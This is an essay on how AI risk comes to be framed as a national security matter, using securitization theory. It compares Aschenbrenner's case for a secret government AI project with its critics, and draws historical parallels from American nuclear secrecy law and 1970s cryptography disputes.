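# Treating AI Risk as a National Security Matter: Consequences for Surveillance, Secrecy and Open Research

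## Securitization and the framing of AI risk as a national security matter

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations in Copenhagen developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and others have since applied it to terrorism, migration, climate change and disease. Governments, companies and researchers now often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as something on which the survival of a nation or of humanity may depend. People who accept that description may also accept measures they would otherwise resist, such as secret research, surveillance of computing, or limits on what scientists may publish. Governments have made similar claims about nuclear physics, cryptography, telephone records, pathogens and research ties with China, and the results are some guide to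 what to expect with AI.

### The Copenhagen School's account

The Copenhagen School is named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver worked. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies and borders to include poverty, human rights and the environment. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, objected that the word keeps its older associations. Calling pollution a security problem suggests an enemy and a defence, and gives the state the leading role in the response, which he thought was not always an improvement. He proposed studying what people do when they use the word. On his account, "security" is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like a bet or a promise. An official who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

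Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a general framework on this idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains part by part. A speaker with some authority, usually a minister, an official or another member of an elite, names a referent object, meaning the thing under threat, such as a state, an economy, a religious community or even a species. The speaker claims that something endangers the object's existence and that the danger is urgent, then calls for an exceptional measure, meaning a power, secret or restriction that people would not normally accept. This is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measure, at which point the issue becomes securitized.

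In securitization theory, the audience can be the public, a legislature, or a small circle of military or political leaders. This makes the theory awkward to apply to secret programmes, because a few dozen people with clearances may accept a threat and a measure against it years before anyone else hears of either.

An issue can be securitized and still be a real threat. The term describes how people talked about the issue and what they then allowed, and establishing how dangerous it was takes a separate inquiry. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet since September 2001 governments have answered terrorism with mass surveillance and war while treating road deaths as a fact of life. Terrorism is not harmless, but the comparison shows that the size of a danger does not determine how a government handles it.

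Wæver preferred "less security, more politics", because the elites who claim the special right also decide when it applies. Challenging them, he wrote, is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. He was therefore interested in desecuritization, the return of a securitized issue to ordinary political debate and rules. He saw an example in the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when Western politicians tried to reassure Eastern European governments so that they would stop treating contact with the West as a threat to their survival. Some critics of the school, however, think climate change is so grave that governments ought to securitize it, because nothing else will mobilise the resources.

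Early securitization theory dealt mostly with states and similar groups because, as Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, such groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who claims to act for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They added the term macrosecuritization for securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity. Nathan Sears, who wrote a history of such attempts, attributed their poor record mainly to rivalry between great powers.

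### Ordinary regulation and three legal tools

Much government action against danger involves no securitization. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American texts about AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish three ways of talking about a hazard, which they adapt from research on climate policy. The language of threat concerns direct harm to something whose survival matters, and speakers use it to justify secrecy and action without the usual constraints. The language of risk concerns conditions that could lead to harm, and it supports precautions such as safety margins. The third is the language of normal politics, in which people treat the issue as one benefit or burden among others and bargain over it.

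Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the language of risk as a milder kind of securitization. Under the definition used here, it mostly doesn't qualify, because an official who asks for inspections and safety margins is not asking anyone to suspend the normal rules. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. But the boundary is blurred in practice, because an institution can start to treat an issue as a threat without anyone declaring it one.

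Once a government acts, it relies largely on three legal tools: classification, export control and compulsory reporting. Classification restricts information to people with a security clearance. In the United States it ordinarily covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so most private research falls outside it. Export control requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or people. It also applies at home, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" even when both people are in the United States. The rules largely exempt published research, so scientists have a legal reason to publish, which can worry officials. Compulsory reporting leaves a developer free to act but requires it to tell the government what it is doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order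 on AI required this of companies that trained models above a set amount of computing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers routinely report to regulators. But Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry in the national defence, so even the mildest of these tools rested on a security statute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

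### How AI came to be framed this way

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 "speech acts" about AI from American government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Security was the most common code, with 1,367 instances, followed by risk with 1,135. Threat had only 383.

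Biden's 2023 order focuses more on regulation and less on militarization than a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress created to advise it and the President. Regulation made up 20.32% of the study's codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while militarization made up 1.60% and 10.67%. The report also refers to China 696 times.

Part of that gap was there from the start, since a commission with "national security" in its name will write about the military. The study likewise concludes that an institution's mandate shapes the language it uses. It also considers whether the party in power explains the gap. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but a 2020 Trump order leaned towards the language of risk, and the study leaves the question open. In the Copenhagen School's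 terms, the study is good evidence of securitizing moves but weak evidence of securitization, because a word count cannot show whether any audience was persuaded.

Scientists mostly treated humanity as a whole as the referent object, the thing to be protected. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as macrosecuritization in the language of threat. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists also sought to protect humanity, but they asked for technical research and an international regime rather than emergency powers.

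In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This changed the institute's focus but involved no exceptional measures, because the institute gained no new legal power over companies.

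China's government also frames AI as a security matter. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government used talk of security to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its AI plans. Zeng linked this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the regime's concern for its own safety, and thought it could harm China's aims by turning policy inward. China and Western countries can also cite each other's statements as grounds for alarm.

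Wæver noted that security has traditionally been a contest of wills, and that environmental damage fit this idea poorly because it is mostly unintended. AI risk includes both deliberate threats, such as a spy stealing a model or a terrorist using one, and accidents, such as a company losing control of its own system. A speaker who wants exceptional measures will probably find them easier to justify by pointing to the spy, which may be why warnings about accidents so often become warnings about China.

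### The case for state-led security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made that connection explicitly in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He argues that nothing else would be adequate.

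Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore opposes leaving it to a start-up, which he likens to letting a taxi company improvise the atomic bomb. He argues that a chief executive who alone controlled such a system might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and military custom have restrained the state's use of force for centuries. He also thinks commercial rivals would be tempted to skip safety work. He considers regulation too slow for this period, which he says will be "more like fighting a war", with the facts changing every week and officials having to act on ambiguous data.

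Of the arguments for treating AI as a national security matter, the risk of theft leads most directly to secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from the algorithmic secrets used to make it. He estimates that the secrets could be worth as much as a ten- or hundredfold advantage in computing power, and describes laboratories where thousands of people had access to them with almost no background checks. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance to single digits.

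Aschenbrenner proposes exceptional measures. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". They would know only what their own task required, and the state could threaten to imprison anyone who leaked. He answers the objection that this would slow research by arguing that a country is better off moving at 90% of its speed and keeping its discoveries than moving at full speed and losing them all. He does not want everything to stay secret permanently, and expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials. He thinks defence contracts or a joint venture between the government and the companies might suffice instead of outright nationalisation.

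Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the state will step in whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive". His critics have concentrated on this claim, replying that a forecast addressed to people who can make it come true is partly a cause of what it predicts. The project he has in mind would cost trillions of dollars, which no legislature would approve for an ordinary technology, so it depends on persuading officials that national survival is at stake. Once they believe that, they will race even if no rival does. Aschenbrenner counts on using an American lead to slow down for safety when necessary, but officials who equate supremacy with survival will find that very hard. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a rival state which fears being permanently overtaken also has a motive to attack the other's data centres first.

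The strength of this reply depends on why governments get involved. If the technology's power is enough to involve them, a forecaster who keeps quiet only makes them act late and unprepared, which is the danger Aschenbrenner sees. If governments respond mainly to how people describe the technology, his critics have the stronger argument.

A national framing can also benefit other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule requiring American companies to protect their model weights from China. Although the motive is rivalry, the same security measures also keep the weights from terrorists anywhere. They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than whether officials are focused on a danger that states share, such as an engineered disease, or on a rival they want to beat.

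### Prophecy, interest and lower standards

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubted that the US government would take over AI development. He noted that military contracts for AI were still a tiny part of the defence budget, and that President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for computing centres, almost entirely in civilian terms. He argued that the commercial industry was funding its own progress and was ahead of China's, and that a takeover would be expensive and would offend the technology investors in Trump's coalition. Leicht allowed that an external shock could outweigh all these reasons.

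Leicht then asked why so many people spoke as if the matter were settled, and found that several of them stood to gain. Established laboratories could use security requirements to keep out new competitors. Defence suppliers wanted contracts. Safety advocates had found that Republicans who would not regulate a consumer product might agree to make a strategic weapon reliable. Others with no such interest then adjusted their proposals to the policy they expected, which made it more likely. Leicht jokes about the rush to rename safety institutes, which Britain had done weeks earlier. These interests do not make the case for securitization wrong, and Leicht accepts that supporting it is reasonable. The essay's boldest claim is that nobody can undo securitization once information is secret and agencies have budgets to defend. Leicht gives little evidence for this, but the history of older technologies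 can supply some.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr argued that a democratic society must decide how much risk it will bear, and that experts should only measure it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in daily life. No public body had set a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West charge that companies and safety organisations offered talk of a race against China in its place. One of their examples is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They object that AI companies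 borrowed the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or specifying a use. Khlaaf and Myers West are also sceptical about what AI can do, but their point about thresholds does not depend on that, because who sets the limit matters more as systems become more capable.

The language of national security can also encourage deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, though the ban never became law. Abiri argues that dropping safety rules fails to achieve its aim because any lead gained this way does not last, as the measured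 gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

Here companies and politicians used a claim of mortal danger to ask for less state power, whereas the Copenhagen School expected such claims to bring more. A government can do both, relaxing its safety rules for companies while it tightens secrecy and export controls. We therefore cannot tell from the national security label alone whether more control will follow or less.

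### What the cases can test

Each side in these disputes has made claims that history can bear out or contradict.

| Position | What the cases should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: the state will take charge, and must | Governments step in once a technology's military value is plain, and secrecy keeps it from rivals for years | Governments stay out, or rivals obtain the knowledge anyway |
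| His critics: the framing creates the danger | Officials race against a rival who is not racing, or carry on after the rival has stopped | Measures aimed at a rival protect other countries too, or lead to an agreement |
| Leicht: interested parties promote securitization, and nobody can undo it | Those who gain from a measure argue for it, and it outlives the threat | A government gives up a power or opens what it had closed |
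| Khlaaf and Myers West and Abiri: security talk weakens safety | Safety rules loosen for the sake of speed | Safety rules tighten on the strength of the same claim |

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. One clear reversal would refute the claim that securitization is irreversible. It is harder to judge whether secrecy worked, because that requires guessing what a rival would have done with the knowledge. Past cases also give no good estimate of how often alarms come to nothing, because such alarms leave little evidence.

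The older cases are nuclear research, cryptography, telephone records, pathogen research and research ties with China. The AI cases are the monitoring of chips, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), American control over the release of models, and the 2026 pause in research on code-breaking. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who claimed what threat, and to which referent object?
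2. What exceptional measure followed?
3. What did the measure do to surveillance, secrecy and openness?
4. What, if anything, ended it?

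## Nuclear research: secrecy by law since 1946

Under American law, most new information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Congress made this rule in 1946. Physicists had begun keeping their own work secret several years earlier, before any official asked them to.

### Physicists as their own censors

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Physicists in several countries soon saw that if each split released two or more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared such a discovery for five years. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission results quiet, and got the answer "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being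 cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that the bomb would work.

Szilard and a few friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals, to secure the credit, but ask the editors to delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, and his refusal was enough to end the plan. He disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years off, and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. His team also needed the credit to raise money. In April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

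Self-censorship worked a year later, when German troops were overrunning France. The American government still took no part. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually under their original dates. The *Physical Review* printed withheld papers on plutonium in 1946, after its editor had consulted the scientist who led the Manhattan Project's declassification work (APS News, 2024).

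The best evidence that this censorship mattered concerns carbon. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but eventually he did. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might have corrected the Germans' mistake, as does Quist in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification. Nobody knows whether they would then have built a bomb. The censorship also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer carried work on fission and warned Stalin that this probably meant a secret weapons project.

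Scientists also introduced some of the rules they later resented. In 1940 the civilian committee that organised American weapons research decided to tell each person only what their own task required. Quist attributes this to a wish to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army took over uranium work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and applied the rule much more strictly. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but it continued after American investigators found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. This is the pattern Aschenbrenner's critics expect, although the United States was still at war with Japan.

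### International control or national secrecy

After Hiroshima, many atomic scientists argued that no country could stay safe for long by keeping the bomb to itself. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada endorsed this view. According to the teaching slides Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), they declared that there was no defence against nuclear weapons and that saving civilization required international control. This was a macrosecuritizing move, meaning that it presented nuclear weapons as a threat to civilization as a whole rather than to a single country.

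*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by a board of consultants to the State Department, rejected a treaty that relied on inspectors alone, because it would need a great many of them, governments would resent them, and able scientists would not want to do detective work. It proposed instead that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, beginning with the supply of uranium. The document became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson, who oversaw the work, and Lilienthal, who chaired the board. Its main author was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that Oppenheimer wanted control to rest on something other than secrecy. The plan concentrated on uranium for that reason, since nobody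 can make a bomb from knowledge alone.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, Baruch added automatic punishment for violations to the plan, and promised that the United States would give up its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. He also insisted that no country be able to veto a punishment. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months of talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, then opposed it in the Security Council.

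Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, without waiting for the outcome. The Act forbade officials to share information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, so the secrecy was in principle temporary.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Nathan Sears made this episode one of three main cases in his doctoral dissertation, a history of macrosecuritization. In the abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that great powers choose between two accounts of a dangerous technology: either it threatens humanity and states must restrain themselves together, or a rival threatens the nation and the nation must stay ahead. In his view, control fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the technology, and which account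 prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong each account's advocates are at home, and what leaders believe.

Much of the American record fits this pattern. Baruch appealed to humanity when he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", but his plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also pushed Congress towards a harsher secrecy law. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) similarly find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes of control can win broad support, but that much of that support may be shallow or cynical.

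Other explanations do not depend on how Americans described the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment emphasises that Stalin was developing his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty or locked in an American advantage, even briefly. The Soviet state also treated its closed borders as a defence and its veto as protection against a hostile majority, and Baruch's plan would have weakened both. The order of the steps was another obstacle, because whichever side disarmed or opened up first would be exposed if the other cheated. Even two governments that sincerely feared for humanity would have faced this problem.

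*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but emphasises timing more. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by the same author, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the danger to humanity and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had arranged their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up.

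Sears's account explains well why the American offer hardened between March and June 1946. It explains the failure less well, because Stalin would probably have refused the consultants' version too. If his refusal is also attributed to thinking in national terms, then any refusal by a great power confirms the theory, and it becomes hard to say what would count against it. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, also doubts that the two framings must exclude each other, and argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security.

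### How Restricted Data works

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final Act covered both. It created a category called Restricted Data, covering "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Only the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, could release data from this category. Quist considers these controls stricter than any Congress has imposed before or since.

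Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that releasing a piece of government information would harm national security. A secrecy order on a patent also requires an official to issue it. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". If a physicist with no government job, grant or clearance works out something new about making nuclear weapons that fits the definition, the notes are Restricted Data as soon as they exist, and anyone who wants to see them needs a security clearance. Officials can remove information from the category but have no power to add it, because the law has already done so. The reasoning is that a discovery in this field could be too dangerous to leave unprotected until an official notices it.

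The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court to block such a disclosure. Two early commentators, quoted by Quist, compared the arrangement to a tribe walling up its fearsome image of the god of war in a temple and forbidding even the attendants to see all of it.

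### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the government invoked the doctrine in court against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had seen no secret documents. He had put the account together from encyclopedias and other published material, visits to weapons plants, and interviews. He and his editors opposed the arms race and argued that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about it. They also argued that secrecy protected little, since a reporter had been able to work out the "secret".

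The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers over secrecy, told the magazine that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and in March the government sued. Its lawyers argued that even if all the information Morland used was already public, he had combined it into something that was not, and that the result was secret from the start.

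Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In 1971 the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren distinguished that case because those papers were about the past and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He accepted that Morland's article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would curtail its freedom, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The case is close to a textbook example of securitization, with the judge as the audience the government had to persuade.

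The injunction lasted less than six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping to defend the magazine, found a report containing weapon design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Quist records that the same man had found another such report there a year earlier. The government argued that a mistaken release did not make the contents public. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, saying there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn.

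By dropping the case, the government also avoided a ruling from the appeals court, which had heard arguments only days before. No higher court has since decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise. Four physicists wrote a book about the affair, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), and the House Committee on Government Operations studied the doctrine alongside patent secrecy and the control of cryptography.

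### What secrecy protected and what it cost

In 1997 a panel reviewing classification policy for the Department of Energy concluded that secrecy "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon. It thought secrecy could add a great deal to the cost and time of developing more advanced ones. The panel's members came from inside the classification system and had no obvious reason to understate the value of secrecy, so their estimate is probably fair.

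Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union for long. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviets detailed information, and they tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, told Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb worked, which everyone learned when it was used. The United States also published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, a few days after Hiroshima. James Chadwick, who led the project's British scientists, thought the report would save another country no more than three months. After Fuchs's spying was exposed in 1950, the United States sharply reduced its exchanges with Britain, even though Britain was an ally.

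The history of proliferation includes evidence both for and against the value of secrecy. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a bomb on paper, and they produced a credible design. This supports Oppenheimer's view that fissile material is the real obstacle. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, took secret plans for enriching uranium home to Pakistan, whose bomb programme relied on them. Pakistan would hardly have needed stolen plans if the information had been easy to work out, so this secret was worth keeping.

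Openness helped some programmes too. India used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 test.

Secrecy harmed the weapons programme itself. Quist reports that strict separation of tasks significantly delayed the Manhattan Project at least once, and may nearly have led to a nuclear accident at Oak Ridge, where workers enriched uranium. Secrecy also harmed the public. In 1947 and 1948 officials of the Atomic Energy Commission told their classification staff not to release documents on radiation experiments that the Manhattan Project had carried out on people. Their reasons included "public relations" and possible lawsuits, which had nothing to do with a foreign enemy. The government did not give a full account of the experiments until the 1990s.

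The longer-term harm to science is harder to measure. In November 1945 Groves asked seven leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and three Nobel laureates, what the government should release. They answered that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty. The government largely followed their advice, releasing basic science early and keeping weapons secret, so nobody can test their prediction.

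### Loosening and re-review

Congress first relaxed nuclear secrecy substantially in 1954, during the Cold War, when it replaced the 1946 Act. In December 1953 President Eisenhower had proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and American companies wanted to build reactors. The 1946 Act had let the Commission release information only if this would not adversely affect the common defence, which was hard to show because almost any fact might help an enemy a little. The new Act allowed release unless publication carried "undue risk". The Commission also created a simpler security clearance for industry.

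Reviewers then went through 30,773 secret reports in less than a year and declassified 10,916 of them. According to a later Department of Energy account, the government had released all its basic nuclear science by 1953 and everything on civilian power by 1959. These releases count against Leicht's claim that nobody can undo securitization. Officials released a large part of their secrets while the rival they feared was still arming. They did so because industry and diplomacy had given powerful people a reason to want openness.

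In the 1970s, after the leak of the Pentagon Papers, the Commission set out to declassify documents that didn't need to be secret, but its haste led to mistakes. At Los Alamos, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. Congress's auditors found that 6% of the documents declassified there should have stayed secret, including the reports on the library's open shelves.

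The end of the Cold War prompted a second opening. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began the Openness Initiative with what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. Large document reviews followed, along with a public database and a re-examination of what still needed protection. The 1997 panel recommended that Congress abolish the "born classified" rule, so that information would become Restricted Data only when the energy secretary designated it. Congress adopted neither this proposal nor that of an internal 1990 study, which had advised removing privately generated information from the category.

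Instead, Congress tightened the rules in 1998. Other agencies were releasing old records in bulk under a separate order from Clinton, and some of their files contained nuclear secrets. The new law required page-by-page review of historical records unless they were "highly unlikely" to contain any. In 1999 the department checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released and found nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them, about 1.6%. Its later audits of some 184 million pages found 654 documents containing such secrets. The errors were rare, and checking for them slowed the release of records that had nothing to do with weapons. The last public edition of the department's yearly list of everything it had declassified is from January 2001, and later editions were for official use only.

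In the mid-1990s, about half of the information on weapon technology and about half of that on separating uranium isotopes was still secret. Today the main secret areas are the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them, and naval reactors. The "born classified" rule still applies to new work in these areas, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information* covers any person who might generate such information. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately. Companies can now build power reactors from published science, but anyone who discovers a new way to make bomb fuel still needs the government's permission to publish it.

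## Academic and commercial cryptography, 1975 to 2000

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on cryptography, the making of codes that keep messages secret. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) broke foreign codes and designed American ones. When university researchers began to publish strong codes, the agency's director wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrain them. He failed to get one, and by 2000 Americans could publish strong encryption freely and sell it to most of the world.

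### The end of a monopoly

Older ciphers required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, which is hard to arrange among thousands of strangers on a computer network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a solution called public-key cryptography, in which each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, called RSA, which is secure as long as nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key.

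Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal agency account quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. British codebreakers had found the same ideas a few years earlier and kept their work secret until 1997, which delayed public knowledge of the ideas by only a few years.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that arms-export rules covered technical articles on encryption and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. The institute had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium where his group would present more. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered where he worked. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein,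 1982), a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that if a court convicted him, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their own papers, but after talking to their families they stood on the stage while he presented for them. The government took no action. The letter had no official standing, but it had a small chilling effect, as fear of punishment led people to give up something lawful.

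Hellman also made a security argument, writing in a memo to the lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography "poses an internal national security threat" because businesses were coming to depend on computers. He wanted to protect the country's own messages, while the NSA wanted to protect its ability to read foreign ones. He had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not tell him.

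### Secrecy orders on private inventions

In October 1977 a foundation applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the principles of the device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons and no end date. After protests from the university and in the press, the government withdrew it in June 1978, calling it a "bureaucratic snafu".

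A second secrecy order covered the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that would sell for about $100. According to Time, its four inventors had already turned down research contracts and consultancies from the NSA. The NSA's own history of the case is quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). According to that history, the agency's research staff and the staff who protected American communications saw no need for secrecy because the design relied on techniques already in the open literature, but the codebreaking staff disagreed. The director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security", then lifted the order that October after another public controversy.

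Both orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which extended a wartime power into peacetime. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. The current list is classified, but the 1971 edition included solar generators and inflatable boats. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must impose an order, as the office restated in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor then gets no patent and may not discuss the invention.

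An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it without limit. Inventors can petition against an order and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing why the government imposed it. They can also claim compensation, but a House committee in 1980 found this right "more illusory than real". Nestor thinks the orders may be unconstitutional as prior restraints, meaning official bans on speech before anyone has heard it. Few inventors can argue this in court, because they may lose their standing to sue once the government lifts the order. Similarly, the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before a higher court could rule.

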